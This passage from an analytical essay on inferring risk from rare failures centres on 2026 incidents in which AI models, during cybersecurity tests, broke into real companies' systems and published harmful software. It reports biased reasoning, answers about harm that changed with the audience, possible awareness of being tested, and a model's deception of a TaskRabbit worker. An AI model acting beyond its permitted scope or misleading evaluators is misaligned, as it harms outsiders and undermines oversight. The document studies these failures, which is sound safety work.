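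Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise and took data from the company in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it before the repository removed it. An internal research model broke into the system of an unrelated company, recognised that the company was real and stopped. All three models ran without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

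This first search missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

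### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" from the research model, the newest of the three, because it had stopped by itself, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

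Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew the July interpretation. The company regretted treating the models' written reasoning as proof of what they believed. It identified two faults that it had seen before in milder forms. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when somebody could get hurt.

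Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each computer output from the incident by itself, judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it almost never did so during the task.

Anthropic also restarted the run shortly before Mythos 5 committed to the harmful plan, and edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the edits. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, more doubt about that should have made it attack less often.

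When told plainly that the connection led to the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminding the model which systems were in scope also helped, but the effect soon weakened. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

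Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It wrote openly that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Its behavior depended on permission, and further proof that the company was real made no difference. In the unedited situation, the model accessed the company's system in about 69% of reruns. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to 23%, mostly limited to reading, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

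Anthropic put less weight on two other kinds of evidence. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told the answer was private and in 13% otherwise, which suggests that what it said depended partly on who would read it. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words sometimes indicated that the environment was real while the model was writing that it was simulated. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls their results inconclusive on their own.

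The operational failure was still a cause. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The open connection is like the power line in the earlier example of the floating infant, where the accident needs both an external hazard and something about the child. The July reading was correct about the hazard but included too little about the model.

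Anthropic both built and investigated the models, so an outside check is valuable. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can see a wide range of transcripts, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of a separate document, Anthropic's August risk report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from that report alone.

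### Running the incident again

Most of these findings come from resampling, in which investigators cut the record of a run at a chosen point, give the model everything up to that point and let it continue. Because the model samples its output at random, the continuation differs from one rerun to the next. Another model supplies the replies that real computers would have sent, so the reruns harm nobody. A grading model then checks whether the action in question happened again.

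The share of reruns in which the system takes the action estimates how likely it is to do so in that exact situation. This is an elicitation probability in which the "query" is a transcript that may be hundreds of steps long.

Resampling changed the assessment most for the internal research model. Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had recognised the real company, and let it take up to ten further actions. It stopped its attack in only 5.5% of the reruns. The recorded run, on which Anthropic had based some of its optimism in July, was therefore unusual, and the model's good conduct at that moment was probably luck.

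The evidence did affect the model's behaviour, though. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, the share of reruns in which the model stopped fell from 5.5% to zero. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. Recognising a real company made stopping possible, but on most reruns the model did not conclude for itself that the situation was real.

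The model might have stopped in far more than 5.5% of complete runs. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. A long run would then probably end well, usually at a moment when stopping was unlikely, because stopping was unlikely at every moment. If instead the model's decisions were strongly correlated, so that a copy that carried on once would nearly always carry on again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

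The harmful steps were much more repeatable than the stop, and too repeatable to reasonably blame on an unlucky sample. Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of reruns when it was restarted for one turn from the point where it had committed to its plan. Opus 4.7 went ahead in about 83% from the point where it had found the real company, and the research model did so nearly every time from the point where it had turned to its target's neighbours. The 45% given above for Mythos 5 starts from the same point as the 77%, but it comes from a different experiment that counted actions outside the test environment over five turns.

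When resampled, the model starts with a long record of its own earlier actions, which may lead it to continue in the same direction. The fading effect of the reminders suggests that this tendency was strong. The 77% figure therefore applies to a model whose own actions have already brought it close to an attack, and doesn't measure how often models get that close.

The problem is worse when researchers give one model another model's record. At the point where the research model had stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of reruns, Mythos 5 in fewer than 1%, and six other models in none. Opus 5 was one of those six, yet it refused every time to take the step Mythos 5 had committed to. How models rank can therefore depend on which record the researchers choose and which moment in it. Anthropic does not treat these reruns as a reliable guide to how the newer models would behave from a fresh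 start.

### One behaviour, several rates

To see how models behave from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic based these figures on 150 runs. If each model had 150 runs, chance could easily explain the difference between the two newer models, but not the higher rate for Mythos 5.

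In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar incident, in which models had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. It had deliberately allowed internet access in the test. UK AISI had run the challenge 122 times across several models, and a model took unsanctioned action in ten of those runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

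Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI then tested whether the worst of these runs was an isolated case (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They put eight models through 100 varied simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to do this in 60% of runs.

These studies give very different rates for broadly the same kind of behaviour:

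| Class of runs | Runs with harmful action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wider scan of transcripts, all models | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's first review of cybersecurity tests, all models | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| UK AISI's challenge with real internet access, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| UK AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 | not given as a count | 60% |
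| Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5 | not given as a count | 82% |

The highest rate is more than 50 million times the lowest, which is a practical example of the reference-class problem from philosophy. Most of the difference comes from the denominators. In nearly all of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no route to an outside system, or no reason to look for one. In the replication, every run gave the model a route and a task it could not complete by permitted means.

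The most useful figure for judging Anthropic's incidents would be the share of real tests that went wrong among those where the model was stuck and the internet was open. Anthropic has not published the number of such runs. Seven failures would be a rate of 70% if there were ten runs, but 0.1% if there were 7,000. The AISI challenge comes closest to providing this rate, since the internet was real and every run was of the same kind. But it had only 43 runs, so its 21% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

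Several other differences make the rows of the table hard to compare. The first two rows combine many models, including older ones that were less able to carry out an attack, while the others cover only Mythos 5. The definitions of harm also differ. Four of the six runs in the first review repeated one exercise and hit the same company, so they share a cause and should not count as four independent failures. The two large searches may also have missed cases, as the first one did.

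The replication also used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, which Anthropic thinks probably pushed the rates up. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had written that the whole environment was simulated or that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. These statements were correct because the replication was simulated, whereas similar statements in the original incident were wrong. A model that acts harmfully because it has correctly recognised a simulation might behave better towards real people.

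Anthropic and AISI take somewhat different positions on this point. Anthropic is cautious about extending its results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Their argument is good, because the incidents showed that a model can write this when it is false. In their reruns of the AISI incident, they added up to 16 details indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every rerun they observed, although it usually acknowledged the harm when asked about it separately. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

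The two sets of simulations also gave different results for the newer models. Opus 5 acted harmfully in 31% of Anthropic's runs and tried to deliver harmful code in 1% of AISI's. For Mythos 5.1, the figures were 33% and 0.3%, about a hundredfold difference. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and the scenarios also differed. Neither figure can be used as a model's general rate of misconduct.

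The lower rates for newer models may not reflect better conduct either. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested only 2% of the time, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. AISI's researchers say they cannot tell whether this or better conduct explains the lower rates.

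The replications show that the original incident was not a freak event. Mythos 5 repeated the behaviour in most runs of two independently designed sets of simulations, and in about a fifth of the runs with a real internet connection. Its behaviour still depended on the temptation it faced. In other simulations, of ordinary software work that Anthropic's models could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of their environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs and Sonnet 4.6, an older model, in 70%. In a simplified copy of the OpenAI incident, none of the eight released models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack.

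### Anecdotes that settle a question in medicine

In medicine, a single report of a drug's side effect usually counts as weak evidence, because the patient might have fallen ill without the drug. "Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence", a 2006 paper by Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben in the *British Medical Journal*, argues that there are exceptions. For some adverse reactions, one well-documented case can prove that the drug was the cause, without a trial or a survey to confirm it.

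They sorted these reactions into four groups. In the first, the drug or something the body makes from it turns up in the damaged tissue, as when a patient's kidney stone consists of the drug. In the second, the place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when a tablet sticks in the gullet and causes an ulcer at that spot. In the third, physical or chemical tests can tie the damage to the drug. The fourth consists of infections that come from the product, such as an illness caused by the strain of microbe in a live vaccine.

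A doctor who sees such a case does not need a control group, because a person who had never taken the drug could not have a kidney stone made of it. By the Bayesian arithmetic used earlier for the levitating infant, the finding would be practically impossible if the drug were not the cause, so one case is enough to overcome almost any reasonable doubt.

Like the existence proofs in AI research, such a case shows that the drug can cause the injury, and did so in this patient, but not how often the drug causes it.

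An AI incident can supply similar proof, since a complete log may leave no doubt that a model issued a particular command. The log is less informative about why the model did so, because the same command could result from a lasting tendency, a confusing instruction or one improbable sample. Resampling helps by providing the comparison that the original case lacked. In Anthropic's incidents, the logs available in July established what the models had done, but the interpretation changed only after the company reran the models, giving them different evidence.

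### One crash of a new airliner

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a single accident can also support a forecast. On 29 October 2018, a nearly new 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The type had been in passenger service for less than 18 months. With only one fatal crash to count, the binomial model would have given a range for the true accident rate in which the highest value was about 220 times the lowest.

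Besides the count, engineers had data from the flight recorder, which showed that automatic software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The software was reacting to a faulty sensor that indicated the nose was too high. Every 737 MAX had the same software, which relied on one such sensor at a time, and sensors on other aircraft would fail sooner or later.

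Within weeks, the US Federal Aviation Administration projected about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, in an analysis that a congressional committee made public a year later. The agency warned pilots about the fault but allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The same software had again responded to false sensor readings.

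The first 737 MAX crash resulted from both bad luck and a property of that type of aircraft. The faulty sensor on this aircraft that day was bad luck, like the lightning striking one particular pram. But the software on any 737 MAX would have responded to the fault in the same way. Someone who noticed only the faulty sensor could have dismissed the crash as misfortune.

### When one incident is strong evidence

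A forecast of this kind has the following form:

expected further failures = future runs × share of runs in the dangerous situation × failure rate in that situation

One incident is strong evidence of further failures if an evaluator can use it to fill in the right-hand side. For that, investigators must have traced the cause, so that they know what the dangerous situation is and how the system responds to it. Other members of the class must share that cause, or the failure rate would apply only to the system that failed. The situation must also recur.

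Suppose the file-clearing agent deletes a live database in its first month, on a server whose label was missing. The company reruns the agent from just before the deletion, and it deletes the database in 80% of reruns. If one server in 5,000 has no label, the company should expect 1,000,000 × 1/5,000 × 0.8, or 160, deletions in the next million clean-ups. If the label was missing because of a mistake that can no longer happen, the company should expect almost none. The agent's defect and the rerun results are the same in both cases, but the expected number of deletions differs because it also depends on how often the agent will encounter a server with no label.

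On this test, the Mythos 5 incident is strong evidence about the model but much weaker evidence about its overall failure rate. Investigators have traced the immediate causes fairly well. The task was difficult, the model had an open route to outside systems, and its earlier actions made it more likely to continue. It took unambiguous statements to stop it. Every copy of Mythos 5 has the same weights, and fresh runs at two organisations reproduced the behaviour.

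The deeper cause in training is less certain. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the second, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, the company resumed training from a midway point with a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed, but it has not found a definitive root cause.

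Recurrence is the weakest of the three conditions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and other safeguards are running, but admits it doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in real work. The results from ordinary software tasks are a reason for concern because they show that the tendency extends beyond hacking exercises, and an agent can get stuck in any kind of job. But the researchers made those tasks impossible on purpose, so the results don't show how often customers' tasks are impossible.

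### When an incident reveals little

A thorough investigation can also show that an incident reveals little about the class. In January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese after taking off from New York and lost thrust in both engines. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Investigators traced the cause as clearly as they did for the 737 MAX, and aircraft will certainly hit geese again. But the same birds would have disabled the engines of many comparable airliners, so the accident was not particular evidence against the A320. A fault counts against a class only if its members share the fault and it is more common among them than elsewhere.

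For an AI system, the equivalent would be a harmful run that almost never recurs when investigators restart it, or one that any competent system would have produced from the same false information. If the harm rarely recurs on reruns, the recorded run is unrepresentative of how the system usually behaves, though the system may still be unsafe. The run in which the research model decided to stop was also unrepresentative, and it made the model look safer than it was.

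Testers can also cause an incident themselves. GPT-4's deception of a TaskRabbit worker is a partial example, because a researcher had suggested using the site. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents is another. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the exercise with the command meant for that. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways to finish and broke into an outsider's machine.

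A working exit might have made a large difference. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Nobody has reported the same experiment on the early Opus 4.6, so the comparison is only suggestive. The faulty command also does not excuse everything Opus 4.6 did. Its reasoning never addressed whether it had permission to enter the machines it found, and only 1% of its reasoning steps addressed the possibility that they belonged to somebody unconnected with the exercise. A fair test of Opus 4.6 would be to repair the exit, rerun the exercise many times and count how often the model still attacked an outsider.

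## When one failure could be catastrophic

Whether to keep running a system depends on more than how often it fails. In the earlier example, one failure in 1,000 runs raised the probability that an agent's failure rate is one in 1,000, rather than one in a million, from 1% to about 79%. Suppose the company is deciding whether to run the agent another 10,000 times. It should expect ten failures at the higher rate and almost none at the lower rate, so the overall expected number is 0.79 × 10, or about eight.

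If each failure takes an hour to repair, the company would lose about a day's work, and continuing may be sensible. But suppose each failure has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of a hospital's records. The 10,000 runs then carry about a 0.8% chance of an irreversible loss, which may be far too high, even though the evaluator's estimate of the agent's failure rate is the same in both cases.

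### When a precaution pays

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is worth taking when

reduction in the probability of the loss × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose the company could remove the 0.8% risk by spending $100,000 on backups. It should do so if the loss would be more than about $13 million. With the starting odds considered earlier that were more favorable to the system, the higher rate had a probability of less than 4%, and the backups would be worth buying only if the loss exceeded about $275 million. Some losses are that large, so even someone who thinks the failure was almost certainly bad luck can have good reason to act on it.

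But an expected loss is an average over possible results, and it can be misleading when one of those results is ruin, as it was for the type of organism that either triples or dies out. Suppose the higher failure rate is correct, so each batch of 10,000 runs has a 1% chance of destroying the company, which is worth $10 million. A batch that earns $150,000 looks worthwhile, because the expected loss is only $100,000. After 100 batches, however, there is a 63% chance that the company no longer exists. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of similar companies might still accept the gamble, since the profits would more than cover the failures, but the company's own staff can't spread their risk this way.

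A defender of the rule can answer that $10 million was too low a price for the collapse. If it would also cost staff and customers $10 million, the expected loss per batch is $200,000 and the company should stop. This answer works when people can put a price on the loss, which is much harder if the loss is the end of humanity.

### No second trial

People have mostly learned to handle dangers by surviving them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that trial and error with wars, epidemics and accidents such as Chernobyl has shaped our attitudes to risk. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Nobody could learn from such a disaster afterwards, so people would have to foresee the threat and pay to prevent it without having seen an example.

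Counting past incidents is little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophic failure. No nuclear war has ended humanity in the 81 years since the first atomic bomb, but by the rule of three we can conclude only that the yearly risk is probably below about 4%. A new kind of AI system has no past years to count.

Others can learn from a loss even when it is irreversible for its victims. After the first 737 MAX crash, for example, the rest of the fleet could have been grounded. Trial and error fails completely only when the loss destroys the whole class, or everyone who could have acted on the lesson.

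Smaller failures sometimes give a warning in time. In the company's case, only one failure in 1,000 is irreversible, so the next failure will almost certainly be repairable. If the company stops the agent at that failure and investigates, instead of completing all 10,000 runs, the chance of an irreversible loss falls from about 0.8% to about 0.08%. The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 were warnings of this kind, because Anthropic could study them afterwards. But this works only if the small failures and the large one have the same cause. A deceptive model that behaves well until 2032, as in Hilton's example, might give no warning.

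### Records kept by survivors

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that even a long record without a catastrophe may be misleading. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, intelligent life survives an eruption on 50, and it dies out on the other 450. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their records, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate those observers would calculate.

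In general, if P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q the probability of surviving it, then

true probability / share of survivors who see a catastrophe = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in probabilities based on past frequencies for events that would certainly end humanity. They were writing mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and about evidence that comes from Earth. Astronomers who count asteroids directly can avoid much of the problem.

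Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that the record is still a reliable guide. Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Life is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods at the lower rate. Among planets where life survives, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Dividing 280 by four gives odds of about 70 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. A geologist who counted eruptions and ignored survival would get the same answer, because the chance of surviving one eruption is 10% at either rate.

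Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so survivor bias can't affect her, and she should conclude that the risk is close to the observed frequency. A person on Earth has the same facts, except that they know Earth is their home, and Thomas sees no reason why this difference should change the estimate. He expects some philosophers to disagree, because the eruptions also affect how many people ever exist, and philosophers have competing views on what someone should infer from being one of those people. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, criticised the argument by comparing it with a similar model in which nobody's existence depends on the outcome.

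Thomas has the stronger argument. The figure of 5.5 describes what survivors would see if the risk were one in two, but a forecaster needs to estimate the risk from what survivors have seen. His argument adds no data to a short record, though, so the bound on the risk of nuclear war stays at 4% a year.

It also doesn't rule out ordinary survivorship bias. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If he had chosen the same ten at random in their youth, their survival would be strong evidence. Similarly, if the file-clearing agent put ten of its 1,000 customers out of business, a survey of the remaining 990 would find no ruinous losses. To find those losses, the company would have to trace everyone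 who originally signed up.

### Errors in the calculation

When there is no useful record, experts may calculate the probability of a disaster from theory. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk on the risks of particle physics experiments, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that somebody has made a mistake is far higher than that.

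Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point as a formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe (X) given that the report's argument for safety is sound (A). Suppose that probability is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

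Assuming a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. One safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the analysis. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

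The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. In that case people know roughly what they knew before they read it, so their earlier estimate is a natural value to use. An argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed can therefore reduce that estimate by a factor of about 1,000 at most, however small the calculated probability.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought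 nobody had justified a figure that low and recommended further analysis. The collider has since run for years without harm, but by the rule of three even 15 safe years would only put an upper bound of about 20% on the yearly risk, so nearly all the reassurance still has to come from physics.

When a calculation gives a probability of one in a billion, doubt about the calculation should usually raise the estimate, because almost any alternative figure is higher. If the calculated probability is moderate, doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

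The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Physicists defended the collider partly by arguing that any black holes it made would evaporate. They added that if black holes did not evaporate and could quickly consume the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A second argument helps most if its flaws are independent of the first one's, but experts often share assumptions, so independence is as hard to establish here as it was for different versions of a computer program.

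One of Ord and colleagues' main examples is now disputed. An American collider ran for five years on the argument that it was safe because cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. Max Tegmark and Bostrom then objected that observers would always find themselves on a planet that had survived. Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw in the argument, but Thomas rejects the objection for much the same reasons he rejects the volcano argument. Either way, capable researchers made a mistake about a published safety argument, which supports Ord and colleagues' general point.

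The same correction applies to AI systems. Suppose the file-clearing agent tries to delete a live database once in 100,000 runs, and a separate access rule fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives a one in a billion chance of a deletion per run. If there is a 1% chance that the engineers have overlooked something that makes the rule useless, the estimate rises to about one in ten million. More test runs of the agent would hardly change that figure, but having an outside engineer check the access rule might.

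### High stakes and the standard of evidence

Some people think weaker evidence should suffice when the stakes are high enough. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

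Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, but engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Waiting for warmer weather was justified even without proof that the seals would fail.

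Summerfield and colleagues consider a version of this argument in their critique of research on AI scheming. In this version, researchers should adopt a "liberal decision criterion" and accept any kind of data as evidence of scheming, because scheming could be catastrophic. They reply that the importance of a conclusion must not affect how researchers assess the facts. They argue that letting it do so encourages groupthink and confirmation bias, and that work that turns out not to be credible damages the whole field.

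Most of this disagreement disappears once we separate what to believe from what to do. A doctor may admit a patient with a 5% chance of a heart attack without believing that the patient is having one. By the cost-benefit rule, a precaution that would remove a risk is worth taking when the probability of disaster exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss from the disaster. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, that threshold is 0.1%. Higher stakes lower the threshold without changing the probability. If Summerfield and colleagues thought there was a 2% chance that a model schemes, they could consistently support monitoring it while saying that researchers have not shown that it does.

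An evaluator who lets the stakes influence both belief and action counts them twice. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% probability of failure, but the evaluator calls it 10% to be safe and then multiplies by an enormous loss. The evaluator will be willing to pay ten times too much for a precaution, perhaps with money that could have reduced a more probable danger.

Price is right that the two sides of such a debate have different burdens of proof. This need not mean that one side can use worse evidence, because their claims differ in strength. If the threshold is 0.1%, somebody who wants a precaution has to show that the probability is above it, while somebody who wants to ignore the danger has to show that it is below, which usually takes far more evidence for a new technology. For example, 1,000 test runs without a failure cannot support a claim that the probability is less than one in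 1,000.

Some conflict remains when researchers have to give a yes-or-no verdict. Publishing the claim that a model "schemes" has consequences, and Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider what happens if they are wrong. But a researcher who publishes a probability, along with the number of runs and the conditions, lets readers apply their own threshold. Researchers can also reasonably let the stakes determine where they look. If they search hardest for the most frightening behaviour, they will find more examples of it, so they have to allow for the extra searching when they estimate how common it is.

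A risk threshold also needs a unit of exposure, such as a flight or a run. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. He doesn't specify what would correspond to a flight. A limit of one in ten million for the whole future of AI would be extremely strict. If the same limit applied to each run, a system at that limit would have a 63% probability of causing a catastrophe within ten million runs, which a popular system could complete in a day.

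### Avoiding ruin at any cost

Cost-benefit analysis may be the wrong method for some losses. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that if an action might cause ruin, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and the people who propose it should have to prove that. They define ruin as irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as the extinction of a species. They recommend ordinary risk management for harm that stays local.

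Their first reason is that people take risks repeatedly. A one in 10,000 risk of ruin that looks reasonable once will look just as reasonable the next time, but after 10,000 exposures the probability of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is 99.3%. They also argue that ruin is permanent and therefore infinitely bad, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. And they think uncertainty should make people more cautious. Someone who distrusts climate models, for instance, has to allow for outcomes worse than the models predict as well as better ones, and so should want a stricter climate policy.

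They distinguish between technologies by whether harm can spread. They think small amounts of nuclear power do not call for the principle, because an accident would affect a limited area, but that genetically modified crops do, because they can crossbreed with wild plants and farmers grow the same varieties over huge areas. Many scientists would dispute that judgement about the crops, but the distinction is still useful for AI. The copies of one model share their flaws, so they resemble a single crop variety more than a single reactor.

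The argument from infinite harm has a serious problem, because almost every course of action has some chance of leading to ruin. Banning a technology, for example, might prevent a discovery that would have stopped a pandemic. If any chance of ruin is infinitely bad, then banning the technology and allowing it are both infinitely bad, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, people have to compare the probabilities, as in ordinary risk analysis.

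The argument from repetition also undermines the argument from infinite harm. If humanity faces a one in 10,000 risk of extinction every year from other causes, it can expect to last about 10,000 more years, so the future that a catastrophe today would destroy is immense but finite. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are much too high, partly because they ignore the other risks that would remain. For example, if humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, surviving this one would gain it only about five more centuries on average.

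Repeated exposure to a risk does not make ruin inevitable if people become better at avoiding it. If the risk starts at one in 10,000 and halves with each exposure, the total probability of ruin stays below two in 10,000, however many exposures there are. The argument from repetition is strongest against a developer that keeps taking the same risk without learning anything.

Precautions can be dangerous too. Suppose a hospital's AI agent makes a fatal error once in a million prescriptions, and the tired staff who would replace it make one five times as often. Switching off the agent would then kill more patients than it saved. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention meant to prevent ruin can create new systemic risks. They therefore prefer removing the source of a danger to adding something to counteract it, but in the hospital example, removing the agent is what causes the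 additional deaths.

Another objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm could justify anything. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the money. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world, since nobody can completely rule it out. They reply that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Price answers that experts' probabilities of disaster from advanced AI are far from tiny.

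The pencil reply covers dangers with no known mechanism, and Price's reply covers dangers that many experts consider fairly likely. Neither helps much with a danger that has a plausible mechanism but a probability of perhaps one in a billion. In that case, people have to decide how much to trust a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by a very large number.

Taleb and colleagues' most practical proposal is to use boundaries and barriers to keep a failure local, so that people can experiment and learn from mistakes. This proposal does not depend on the harm being infinite. The company could keep separate backups, release a new version of its agent to a few customers at a time, and prevent one copy from affecting another's servers. If these measures cut the chance that a failure is irreversible from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the risk of an irreversible failure over 10,000 runs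 falls from about 0.8% to about 0.008%. The agent would fail as often as before, but the company could learn from nearly all of its failures.

### Two readings of Maynard Smith

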